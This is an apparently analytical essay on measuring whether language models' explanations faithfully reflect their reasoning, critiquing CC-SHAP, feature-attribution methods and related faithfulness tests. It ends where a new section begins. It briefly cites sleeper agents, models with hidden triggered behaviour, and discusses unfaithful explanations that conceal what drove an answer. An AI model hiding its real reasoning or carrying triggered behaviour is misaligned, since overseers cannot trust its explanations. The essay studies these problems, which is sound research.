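If a control summary of the question scores as high as the explanation, the explanation's score is not evidence of faithfulness, because a text that explains nothing can reach the same score. The explanation could still be faithful. Good summaries and good explanations both mention the important parts of a question, so a faithful explanation might score no higher than a summary.

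### Separate processes that use the same words

If a model picked "windy" by word association and then explained the choice with physics, the same words in the question could influence both outputs. Inferring shared reasoning from agreement therefore requires something like the assumption that two outputs depend on the same inputs only if the same process produced them. Jacovi and Goldberg identified a similar assumption behind many faithfulness tests, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this second assumption doesn't hold for large language models, partly because one model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs.

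Parcalabescu and Frank argue that separate processes are possible, but they don't demonstrate this with an experiment. They cite "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger sets off a hidden behaviour, as an example of consistent outputs that conceal what a model is doing. They also note that a model can use the same parameters for two outputs and still contradict itself. Whether two outputs are consistent therefore doesn't show whether the same parts of the model produced them.

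Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. This may be too strong, because in a transformer, the design behind these models, each new token can draw on internal states computed at earlier tokens, including the states that produced the answer. At least some of the relevant information is therefore available when the model writes its explanation. It is not known whether the model uses that information, and input attributions can't be used to find out because they relate only inputs to outputs.

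Using many examples instead of one doesn't remove the need for a control. If the answer and the explanation shifted together to new words from one question to the next, that would suggest a common cause, but the question itself is a common cause of both.

### Attributions that mislead

The objections so far assume that attributions correctly identify what mattered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) challenges this assumption for a broad class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the framework behind CC-SHAP.

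Their theorems concern methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Here f is the model, x is the input to explain and μ is the distribution of reference inputs. Some models add up separate functions, one for each feature of the input. A method is linear if, for every such model, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

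To see what goes wrong, suppose a model estimates the probability that a bank will approve a loan from the applicant's income alone. The applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is 10,000. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at 40,000 minus the output at 10,000.

- If the output is 0.6 at both incomes but dips in between and is rising steeply at 40,000, the attribution is zero. A small rise in income would nevertheless help the applicant.
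- If the output is 0.2 at 10,000 and is flat at 0.6 around 40,000, the attribution is 0.4. A small rise in income would make no difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has exactly that behaviour there and that number as its attribution. They prove this by keeping the model's behaviour fixed near the input and changing it further away, where some of the baseline lies, until the attribution reaches the chosen number.

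It follows that a user who sees only the attribution cannot reliably tell how the model would respond to a change in the input. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability that a test detects a model that has some behaviour, and specificity the worst-case probability that it clears a model that has a different one. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for every test that uses only the attributions. A test with a sensitivity of 80% can have a specificity of at most 20%, which a user could match by ignoring the attributions and raising the alarm at random 80% of the time.

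The theorem has three conditions. The input must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few distinct values. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. The class of possible models must include certain piecewise linear functions, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them.

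Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. They prove that for one very simple family of random models, the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested how well SHAP and Integrated Gradients identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Both methods performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on local gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the experiments used text.

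The theorem doesn't apply directly to CC-SHAP, which either shows the model a word or hides it, so each word has only two states. But a similar conclusion holds for a simpler reason. CC-SHAP never runs the model on the sails question with "oars" in place of "sails", so two models could have identical attributions for the original question and respond to "oars" in opposite ways. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a model would do with a different input.

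Attributions can also change a great deal with the choice of baseline, enough to make a decisive clue look either unimportant or dominant. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a model's uncertainty to the words of its prompt, uses an invented medical question in which one test result distinguishes between two plausible answers. When the baseline was an average over 128 training prompts, the test result received 2.07% of the total attribution, less than the average passage of the same length. When the baseline was a closely matched prompt, it received 52.59%. The second figure is high partly because words that were the same in both prompts automatically received zero, and the example is only one question.

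The choice of attribution method matters too. Admoni and colleagues compared how LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same five explanations on more than 10,000 questions. The two methods agreed on the best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but one would expect both figures from two unrelated rankings. If the rankings are unrelated, saying that one explanation is more self-consistent than another means little until one specifies the attribution method.

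Researchers can check some attributions by changing a feature directly and measuring the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a model rather than for words of the input. SHAP's estimates of each feature's importance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects and showed no significant match with their direction.

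The most promising defence of CC-SHAP is that it compares two sets of attributions from the same method, so errors common to both might cancel out if the method distorts the answer's attributions and the explanation's in the same way. But there is no particular reason to expect equal distortions, since an answer is often a single token and an explanation is a paragraph. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that models can behave identically near an input and still have different attributions, so attributions can suggest a disagreement where none exists.

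### Is agreement even necessary?

That last point threatens the more modest claim, which Parcalabescu and Frank defend, that agreement is necessary for faithfulness. A faithful explanation might score low in at least three kinds of case.

CC-SHAP may misjudge an explanation when the model's answer hardly depends on the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that input-based tests are unsuitable for language models because a model may disregard the input and rely on what it learned in training. They cite studies in which models still predicted a sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed one, and answered questions that lacked the necessary information. A faithful explanation of such an answer would say that the wording of the input made little difference. But CC-SHAP's normalisation would inflate the answer's tiny Shapley values into large ratios, which may be mostly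 sampling error. Even a perfectly accurate explanation would have no reason to match those ratios.

This argument doesn't apply to everything a model has memorised. A model that has memorised the capital of France still depends on the words "capital" and "France" to retrieve it, and an explanation that states the fact probably depends on the same words. The argument casts doubt on necessity only when the answer would have been much the same whatever the question said.

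A second case arises when the model relies on something missing from the input. If a model rules out an infection because the patient's record does not mention a fever, a faithful explanation has to mention the missing fever. No token in the record corresponds to that absence, so neither set of attributions can include the most important factor.

The third case is probably the most common. Most words in an explanation supply grammar, background or qualifications, or mention considerations that the model set aside, rather than name the decisive factor. Suppose the answer depends almost entirely on the first of three input tokens, with ratios of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). In a ten-word explanation, one word names this token and has the ratios (1, 0, 0). The other nine are about the rest of the question and each have the ratios (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). The averages are (0.19, 0.405, 0.405), and the CC-SHAP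 score is 0.39. An explanation containing only the word that names the first token would score almost 1. Both explanations could be equally faithful, and the longer one might be more useful to a reader.

Computing attributions for the whole explanation at once, as Admoni and colleagues do, would reduce this last problem. Researchers could also score only the part of an explanation that states the reason, but they would have to decide which part that is, and CC-SHAP would lose the advantage of not requiring interpretation. Neither change would help when the answer ignores the input or when the reason is that something is missing.

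The necessity claim is also hard to apply without a threshold. With a threshold near 1, almost every explanation in Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments would count as unfaithful, but a threshold low enough to accept most of them would rule out very little.

A weaker, more defensible claim is that faithful explanations tend to score higher than unfaithful explanations of the same answer. This claim allows for exceptions, needs no threshold, and can be tested experimentally. On Zaman and Srivastava's fact-checking questions, it held in 54% and 55% of pairs.

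## Do high scores pick out faithful explanations in experiments?

Some researchers already use CC-SHAP scores as evidence about how a model reasons. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of models compressed to save memory, lists CC-SHAP among its faithfulness metrics. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses it on models that flag fraudulent emails, to measure how well a prediction "aligns with its core reasoning". Both uses assume that faithful explanations tend to score higher than unfaithful ones. Researchers can check this by comparing CC-SHAP with other tests, or by constructing explanations they know to be faithful or unfaithful.

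### Seven older tests on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with other tests. The designers of the older tests had each used their own models and data, which made their results impossible to compare, so Parcalabescu and Frank ran everything on the same 11 open models and called the result the Comparative Consistency Bank. It has 100 examples from each of five tasks: E-SNLI, ComVE (the task with the lobsters, where the model picks the sentence that is against common sense), and three tasks about ambiguous pronouns, causal judgement and logical deduction. The bank includes seven older tests:

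- **Counterfactual Edits:** the word-insertion test from earlier, which an explanation fails if it leaves out inserted words that changed the answer.
- **Constructing Input from Explanation:** the tester turns the stated reasons into a new question. The explanation fails if the answer changes.
- **Biasing Features:** the tester adds a hint, such as a suggested answer. The chain of thought fails if the hint changes the answer and the text doesn't mention it.
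- **Early Answering:** the tester cuts the chain of thought short. It passes if the answer changes, because this suggests that the model was using the missing text.
- **Filler Tokens:** the tester replaces the chain of thought with dots. It passes if the answer changes.
- **Adding Mistakes:** the tester puts an error into the chain of thought. It passes if the answer changes.
- **Paraphrasing:** the tester rewords the chain of thought. It passes if the answer stays the same.

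The results for four of the models on E-SNLI show how much the tests disagree. The Constructing Input from Explanation test is missing because Parcalabescu and Frank report it only for ComVE. Results for the older tests are the percentage of examples that passed, while those for CC-SHAP are average scores.

| Test | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b chat | Falcon-7b | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | 65% | 52% | 12% | 58% |
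| Biasing Features | 1% | 38% | 1% | 100% |
| Early Answering | 53% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Filler Tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding Mistakes | 58% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 99% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

LLaMA 2-7b's scores on the six tests range from 1% to 65%. Some of this spread is legitimate, because Counterfactual Edits examines post-hoc explanations while the other five tests examine chains of thought, and a model could be better at one than the other. But the scores on those five tests still range from 1% to 58%.

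The 1% comes from Biasing Features, which may be too strict. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that we shouldn't expect a model to mention a hint that it doesn't recognise as one. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) also argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out the hint does not by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful.

### Why the older tests disagree

Parcalabescu and Frank are not surprised by the disagreement, because the tests work so differently. Their figures also suggest a more specific cause. Early Answering and Paraphrasing both edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, but a change counts as a pass in Early Answering and as a failure in Paraphrasing. If a model's answer changed equally often under any edit, its two pass rates would add up to 100%. On E-SNLI, the sum is between 89% and 105% for 10 of the 11 models.

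If a model relied on the content of its chain of thought, its answer should change when part of the reasoning was missing and stay the same when only the wording was different, so its pass rates on the two tests would add up to nearly 200%. The highest sum in the bank is 131%. This is only a rough check, since a model may have stated its conclusion before the point where the tester cuts the text. Still, both tests seem to measure mainly how easily these models' answers change. In an extreme case, Falcon-7b's answer on E-SNLI almost never changes, so it fails three of the tests almost every time and passes Paraphrasing 99% of the time.

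This makes the older tests a poor standard for judging CC-SHAP. If CC-SHAP disagreed with all of them, it might still be right.

### Chat models, size and correlations

The clearest pattern in the bank is that chat models, which have had extra training to follow instructions and hold conversations, get higher CC-SHAP scores than their base models. The chat version scores higher in 39 of 50 comparisons, which cover five pairs of models on five tasks for both kinds of explanation. It scores higher in 28 of 30 comparisons for LLaMA 2 and Mistral, but in only 11 of 20 for Falcon, about what chance would produce.

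Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that chat training makes LLaMA 2 and Mistral more self-consistent. That may well be right, but it doesn't by itself show that their explanations are more faithful. When asked "why?", a chat model will usually write something about the question, whereas a base model has had no special training to do so. The scores could therefore rise because the explanations stay on topic, and the bank has no control text that would separate this effect from greater faithfulness.

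The older tests don't settle the question either. On E-SNLI, the chat version of LLaMA 2-7b does better than the base version on Biasing Features and Paraphrasing but worse on the other four tests, including Adding Mistakes, where it scores 18% compared with the base version's 58%. When Parcalabescu and Frank average all the tests, base LLaMA 2-7b ranks among the most self-consistent models, even though nine of its ten CC-SHAP scores are negative. They advise caution about this ranking because it combines such different tests, and I think it's better to ignore it.

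Larger models were more accurate but not clearly more self-consistent. The experiments included only two sizes each of LLaMA 2 and Falcon, and one size of each other model family, so a modest trend would have been hard to see.

Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether CC-SHAP agrees with the older tests about individual examples. For each model and task, they correlated the CC-SHAP scores of the 100 examples with the passes and failures on each of the older tests. CC-SHAP agreed most often with Counterfactual Edits, but those 55 correlations average only about 0.07, and the highest is 0.42. Nine are 0.20 or more, compared with the one or two you would expect if the measures were unrelated. The two measures are therefore probably related, but knowing one result would help very little in predicting the other.

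The correlations with Adding Mistakes are more confusing, because that test has the second-highest number of clearly positive correlations with CC-SHAP and also the highest number of clearly negative ones. Parcalabescu and Frank suspect that the editing causes this, since tests of this kind depend on the quality of each edit and on whether the model understands it.

They also combined the two approaches on a question about reading. They inserted the word "outside" into the question and recalculated the attributions for five models. In all of them except GPT-2, the attributions of the answer hardly changed, while those of the explanation changed a lot. If the answer and the explanation had the same basis, we would expect the edit to affect both similarly. This is only one question, but it shows that attributions can be used, without relying on the overall score, to detect that an edit affected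 the explanation even when the answer stayed the same.

### GPT-2 as a test case

GPT-2 is useful here because we can be fairly confident that it isn't reasoning its way to good answers. Because it is insensitive to edits, it scores either 0–1% or 98–100% on the older tests of chains of thought on all five tasks. On Biasing Features and Paraphrasing alone, GPT-2 would appear to be the most faithful model in the bank.

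Parcalabescu and Frank say one advantage of CC-SHAP is that it still works for a model as weak as GPT-2. In nine of the ten settings, GPT-2's average score is between −0.06 and 0.08, which seems about right for a model whose explanations have little to do with its answers.

The tenth setting, chains of thought on ComVE, is a problem. GPT-2 scores 0.35 there, the highest average in the whole bank (the next highest is 0.26), but it picked the right sentence 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The chat version of Mistral was right 62% of the time in the same setting and scored 0.14.

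Poor accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because a model could accurately describe a bad method. But in the printed example from this task, GPT-2 just repeats questions about the lobsters and doesn't describe any method. If most of its other texts for the task were similar, the highest average score in the bank went to texts that explain nothing. The score would then reflect some other similarity between the text and the answer, perhaps that the model tends to depend on the same few words of the prompt whatever it is writing.

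### Keeping the answer and changing the reason

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that they had no independent way of knowing which explanations were faithful. Zaman and Srivastava avoided this problem by changing the information a model relies on, as in the fact-checking example with Berlin and London, so that each explanation is faithful for only one version of the model.

Zaman and Srivastava then give both explanations to the same version of the model, score each one, and count how often the faithful explanation gets the higher score. They call this share the diagnosticity of a measure:

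$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(e_i^{+}) > F(e_i^{-})\bigr]$$

Here n is the number of pairs, F is the measure, $e_i^{+}$ is the faithful explanation in pair i and $e_i^{-}$ is the unfaithful one. The term being summed is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher and 0 otherwise. A perfect measure would have a diagnosticity of 1, and random scores would give a diagnosticity of about 0.5.

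They used three other tasks as well:

- **Analogies.** The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". In one version, the capitals are as they are in reality. In the other, the prompt moves one of the two countries' capitals to a different city. Both versions should still answer "France", but only the unaltered one can do so because both cities are capitals. The altered version has to rely on the fact that both are cities in their countries.
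- **Object counting.** The model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two. If the prompt says that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, the answer is still two, but for a different reason.
- **Multi-step questions.** The model decides, for example, whether the original James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument. One version reads that Sean Connery was born in India and the other that he was born in Germany. The answer is no either way.

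For the same Qwen and Gemma models as before, the diagnosticity of CC-SHAP was as follows:

| Task | Post-hoc, Qwen | Post-hoc, Gemma | Chain of thought, Qwen | Chain of thought, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Analogies | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Object counting | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

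### The analogy results

CC-SHAP's most striking results were on the analogies, where it picked the faithful explanation about 90% of the time for Gemma and about a third of the time for Qwen. Neither figure shows how well CC-SHAP detects faithfulness.

One reason is that the edits probably failed. In Zaman and Srivastava's probability check on the analogies, the faithful explanation had the higher probability less than half the time. They suspect that the new facts conflicted with what the models had already learned about famous capitals. If a model still treated Paris as the capital of France, the explanation about capitals was wrongly labeled "unfaithful".

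The pairs also differ consistently in wording. One explanation in each pair calls the cities capitals, the other calls them only cities, and the faithful one appears to be the same type throughout. A measure that gave higher scores to one of these wordings would therefore get nearly every pair right or nearly every pair wrong, even if its scores did not depend on the model's reasoning. This would explain why the two models' results are so far from 0.5 in opposite directions.

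Object counting may have a milder form of this problem, because one explanation states ordinary facts and the other states altered ones. The fact-checking task is the cleanest test of the four, because both explanations are false in the real world and have the same form, and the edits almost always worked. CC-SHAP's diagnosticity on this task is between 0.54 and 0.60, which is probably the best available evidence that its scores contain some information about faithfulness.

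### What a small advantage over chance can support

Without the analogies, diagnosticity averages about 0.52 for post-hoc explanations and about 0.54 for chains of thought. These are simple averages over two models and three tasks, so they are only a rough summary.

Suppose someone has two post-hoc explanations of the same answer, exactly one of which is faithful. If they always choose the one with the higher CC-SHAP score, they will be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed a coin. The score is therefore close to useless for a doctor or judge deciding whether to trust a particular explanation.

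The advantage may not be due to chance, though. Zaman and Srivastava had 1,000 object-counting questions, and with that many pairs a random measure would score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. Qwen's 0.551 is above this range, but Gemma's 0.466 is slightly below it. So on this task CC-SHAP seems to give higher scores to faithful explanations for Qwen and to unfaithful ones for Gemma. No measure was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, but there were only 200 of them.

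Even if each score contains a little information about faithfulness, averaging over thousands of explanations may not show which of two models is more faithful. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the effects of differences in how long the models' explanations are, how closely they stick to the question and how they phrase things. The analogy results show how large these effects might be. If a preference for one wording can move the result from 0.5 to 0.9, a difference in style between two models could easily hide a real difference in faithfulness or create the appearance of one.

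### Is the test fair to CC-SHAP?

A defender of CC-SHAP could object that it was never designed for what this experiment tests. The new facts are in the prompt, but Zaman and Srivastava leave them out of the attribution calculation and compare only the tokens of the question. In the fact-checking example, the model says no because the prompt includes a sentence saying that Berlin is the capital, but CC-SHAP cannot measure how much either output depended on that sentence. The difference can show up only indirectly, through small changes in how the model uses the words "Paris", "capital" and "France".

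This seems like a good objection to the fact-checking results. It suggests that CC-SHAP should do better when the two explanations emphasise different words of the question, which is the kind of difference attributions are supposed to capture.

Object counting comes closer to this. The true reason involves "countertop" and the false one "grape", or the other way round, and both words are in the question. Yet CC-SHAP does no better here than on fact-checking. This may be because the edits were less reliable than on fact-checking, or because a model has to consider every object in the list to count the fruits, which may make the answer's attributions fairly even. A better experiment would use questions with two clues, either of which is enough for the answer, and train the model to rely on one of them. The unfaithful explanation would then cite the clue that the model ignored. CC-SHAP would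 be hard to defend if it still performed near chance on this test.

The experiment also covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, since both explanations in a pair are sensible, relevant and similar in form. CC-SHAP might be much better at detecting explanations that are unrelated to the question. That would be somewhat useful, although a human reader would probably notice those explanations anyway.

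### Ties and the comparison with other measures

On post-hoc explanations, CC-SHAP looks much better than Counterfactual Edits and Simulatability, and Zaman and Srivastava report that it outperforms both. Counterfactual Edits has a diagnosticity of 0.000 on every task for both models. The diagnosticity of Simulatability, which here measures whether an explanation helps a small Llama model predict the answer, never exceeds 0.08.

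But this comparison isn't fair, because the formula counts every tie between the faithful and unfaithful explanations as a failure. Pass/fail tests often produce ties. Even a test that passed each explanation at random, with a probability of 50%, would favour the faithful one in only 25% of pairs, because the two would tie in half of them. For such tests, 0.5 is not chance level, and a diagnosticity of zero may mean only that the inserted words never changed the answer.

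The same problem affects the finding that graded scores work better than yes-or-no verdicts. For Qwen on fact-checking, Filler Tokens had a diagnosticity of 0.008 as a yes-or-no test and 0.824 when Zaman and Srivastava instead measured how far the answer's probability moved. Some of this improvement is real, since 0.824 is well above chance. The rest comes from breaking ties, and their results don't separate the two. Counting each tie as half a success would have separated them.

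The graded measures for chains of thought rarely produced ties, and CC-SHAP did not stand out among them. On fact-checking, it was behind Filler Tokens (0.824) and Early Answering (0.752) for Qwen, but it had the highest value for Gemma, where those two had values of 0.280 and 0.416. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure and significantly beat chance in five of the eight combinations of model and task, but no measure beat chance in all eight.

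These figures come from the first version of the study, from February 2025, which concluded that all of the measures often fail to beat a random baseline. The version that Zaman and Srivastava published in November 2025 is less negative. It concludes that performance varies between tasks and models, and that Filler Tokens does best overall. Filler Tokens averages about 0.49 over the eight combinations in the February figures, so the revision evidently changed some results considerably. The CC-SHAP values may have changed too, so their second decimal place may not be reliable.

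### Synthetic explanations and small models

Zaman and Srivastava constructed their synthetic explanations from the edited facts so that each would clearly state the relevant reason. They also repeated the experiment with explanations written by Qwen. CC-SHAP's diagnosticity for post-hoc explanations was then 0.547 on fact-checking, 0.414 on object counting and 0.575 on multi-step questions, an average of 0.51. For chains of thought, the average was 0.48. On fact-checking, Filler Tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.475 and lost its advantage. Low scores are harder to interpret here because Qwen's explanations of analogies and object counts often did not mention the edited facts, so neither explanation in those pairs was clearly the faithful one.

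Zaman and Srivastava defend the synthetic explanations by noting that the results from the two versions correlate at 0.90 or more on every task. This is weaker support than it seems, because the correlation is across eight measures, and two of them, Counterfactual Edits and Simulatability, are close to zero in both versions while the others are mostly around 0.5. That gap alone would produce a high correlation, even if the order of the other six differed completely between versions.

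They also edited facts with MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. CC-SHAP's diagnosticity for post-hoc explanations was then 0.541 on fact-checking and 0.580 on object counting, so its weak performance isn't simply due to putting the facts in the prompt.

We don't yet know whether CC-SHAP works better on larger models. Zaman and Srivastava tested four of the other measures on versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend, but they left out CC-SHAP because it was too slow. Paraphrasing did improve on object counting, from 0.741 with 7 billion parameters to 0.936 with 72 billion. If this isn't an effect of wording, it shows that a measure can do well on this benchmark, and that unreliable edits alone don't explain why another measure does poorly.

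## What does training a model for self-consistency change?

Because most explanations score low on attribution agreement, researchers have tried to raise the scores by training the models. Admoni and colleagues were apparently the first to try this. They needed far more data than the 100 examples per task that Parcalabescu and Frank scored. The first version of their study covered more than 23,000 answers from two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each answer had five explanations, and the attributions were computed with LIME.

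The version Admoni and colleagues published in July 2026 adds Integrated Gradients and gives totals of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. These seem to count each of about 21,000 questions once for every combination of model and attribution method. The questions come from four multiple-choice datasets: ECQA (common sense), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), and CODAH (sentence completion).

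The training signal was rank correlation, chosen over cosine similarity. Rank correlation does not favour correct answers, because right and wrong answers score about the same.

### From attributions to preference pairs

For each question, Admoni and colleagues took the explanation with the highest rank correlation and the one with the lowest. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one text to another. In its standard form, DPO minimises

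$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(e^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(e^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(e^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(e^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the question together with the model's answer, $e^{+}$ is the preferred explanation and $e^{-}$ is the rejected one. π is the probability of a text under the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training makes the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one.

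With a large β, a small shift in these probabilities brings the loss close to zero, so the trained model stays near the original. Admoni and colleagues set β between 5 and 9, although values around 0.1 are common. This may be one reason their gains are small.

The attributions are used only to label which text is preferred and don't appear in the loss. The model can therefore learn any difference in wording that tends to separate high-scoring text from low-scoring text, even if it is unrelated to faithfulness. The labels also depend on the attribution method. If the rankings of LIME and Integrated Gradients are unrelated, as their chance-level agreement suggests, Integrated Gradients would reverse about half of LIME's preference pairs.

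### Which model answers and which explains

Admoni and colleagues tested the result in three arrangements. The average rank correlations with LIME, on new questions from the dataset used for training, were as follows:

| Model and dataset | Original model answers and explains | Original answers, trained explains | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
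| 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

All but one of the gains are larger than the reported error, which is 0.004 or less for these averages. The exception is the 3B model on ECQA when the original model answers and the trained one explains. The scores are still low, though, and percentages make the gains look more impressive. For the weakest explanations on ARC-Easy, Admoni and colleagues write that training nearly doubled the 8B model's score, but it went from −0.019 to 0.018.

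The middle column is the most useful because the original model's answers stay fixed, so any gain there comes from the explanations. Nearly all of the 8B model's gain appears in that column, but almost none of the 3B model's gain on ECQA does. The 3B model's score rises only when the trained model also answers, which suggests that training changed how the answers depend on the question, even though DPO only trained the explanations. This is possible because the same weights produce both the answers and the explanations. Accuracy changed by at most a relative 1.5%, but a model can keep its accuracy and still rely on different words in the question.

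Imitation alone had the opposite effect. When Admoni and colleagues trained the 8B model on the best explanations without showing it the worst, the average on ECQA fell from 0.182 to 0.107. They conclude that the contrast between good and bad examples is essential. The fall is still odd, because a model trained to imitate high-scoring explanations should write more of them. Perhaps the change in weights altered the attributions, regardless of the explanations' wording. Scoring the same saved explanations with both the original and the trained model would separate the effect of the wording from that of the weights, but Admoni and colleagues do not report doing this.

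### New datasets and a different attribution method

When a trained model both answered and explained, the gains carried over to CODAH and ARC-Challenge, which were not in the training data. Rank correlations rose by 0.015 to 0.026 in all eight combinations of model, training set and test set. But when the original 8B model answered, the trained explainer scored lower on CODAH than the untrained one's 0.195, with 0.183 after training on ECQA and 0.188 after training on ARC-Easy.

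The 8B model's accuracy on CODAH also fell after training on ECQA, from 81.3% to 77.7%. That is about ten questions out of 278, so the drop may be chance. A check on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found almost no effect. The score for its worst explanations went from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median score fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Admoni and colleagues take this as support for a pattern across model families, but changes this small can hardly support it.

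The gains mostly did not carry over to other attribution methods. After training on ECQA with Integrated Gradients, the 8B model's score under LIME stayed at 0.177, and the 3B model's went from 0.194 to 0.192. Admoni and colleagues also tried a method based on Shapley values and report that improvements were largely limited to the method used for training. They think this is because each method measures a different kind of relevance.

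This may be correct, but it weakens the case that the gains reflect greater faithfulness. If an explanation describes the model's reasoning better, it should score higher under any method that measures what the answer depended on. If scores rise under only one method, someone has to show that this method measures the right thing.

Admoni and colleagues reply that their training did not exploit quirks of the method, since cosine similarity, which they had not trained for, also improved by up to 92.8%. But they calculate cosine similarity and the measure they did train for from the same LIME attributions, so a quirk of LIME could raise both. The 92.8% improvement is also only a rise from about 0.011 to 0.021, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

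Three graduate students also rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 3. Explanations from the original models averaged 2.92, and those from the trained models averaged 2.88. Training evidently did not make the explanations seem strange, but the ratings were not meant to test whether the explanations were faithful.

### Training a model to name the decisive word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used attributions more directly. They worked with Tulu 2, a chat version of Llama 2, at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, whether one sentence follows from another, and what topic a news item was about. For each text, Doi and colleagues hid one word at a time and found the word whose absence most reduced the probability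 of the model's answer. They then trained the model to give explanations based on this word, in one of three styles:

- naming the word, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early";
- copying the text with that word blanked out;
- replacing the word so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early".

Doi and colleagues edited each text as the model's explanation implied and checked whether the model's answer changed. After training, the share of the 13B model's explanations of tweets that passed this test rose from 14% to 26% when the model named the decisive word, from 11% to 20% when it blanked the word out, and from 30% to 60% when it replaced the word. Most other settings also improved, but the 7B model's pass rate for naming the decisive word in news items fell from 25% to 20%.

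The 26% is better than it looks, because the maximum for the original 13B model is roughly 30%. In a sample of 1,000 tweets from the training data, hiding the most influential word changed that model's answer only 30% of the time. With two possible answers, hiding any other single word should not change the answer more often. In the remaining tweets, an explanation fails the test even if it names the most influential word.

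But training may also have changed the maximum. If a model becomes less certain of its answers, almost any edit will change them more often, so its explanations will pass more often without being any better. This is a serious possibility because the 13B model's accuracy fell from 82% to 60% on news and from 81% to 65% on sentence pairs after it was trained to name words, though it rose from 71% to 79% on tweets. Doi and colleagues write that accuracy did not drop significantly.

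A comparison group provides similar evidence. When Doi and colleagues trained the 13B model on correct answers instead of explanations, its accuracy on news rose to 91%, and the share of its named words that passed the test fell from 19% to 10%. A more accurate model's answers are probably harder to change. The 7B model does not fit this account, since both its accuracy on news and its score for naming words fell after explanation training. Doi and colleagues do not report how often hiding a random word changed the answer before and after training, which would help show whether the account is right.

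### Does the skill carry over?

Doi and colleagues trained only on one-word explanations, but the ability to name influential words carried over to lists of any length. On tweets, the 13B model's pass rate for such lists rose from 23% to 44%. The gains on other tasks were smaller. Training on tweets raised the pass rate by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and by 4 on news. The explanation styles that edit the text did not reliably transfer to new tasks.

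Learning one style of explanation also improved others. Models that had learned to name a word on tweets got better at blanking out words and at rewriting the tweet to change the answer. Memorising an output format could not produce this improvement, so the models must have learned something more general.

Training may have taught the model about itself, or just which words usually matter. The words it named most often in tweets included "not", "hate" and "love", and in news they included "Iraq" and "Google". Doi and colleagues suggest that this variety is evidence against a fixed rule. But a person who had never seen the model could guess that "hate" matters in a negative tweet. A useful control would test whether the 13B model's explanations predict its behaviour better than explanations from a similarly trained 7B model do.

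### Rewarding an explanation for mentioning an influence

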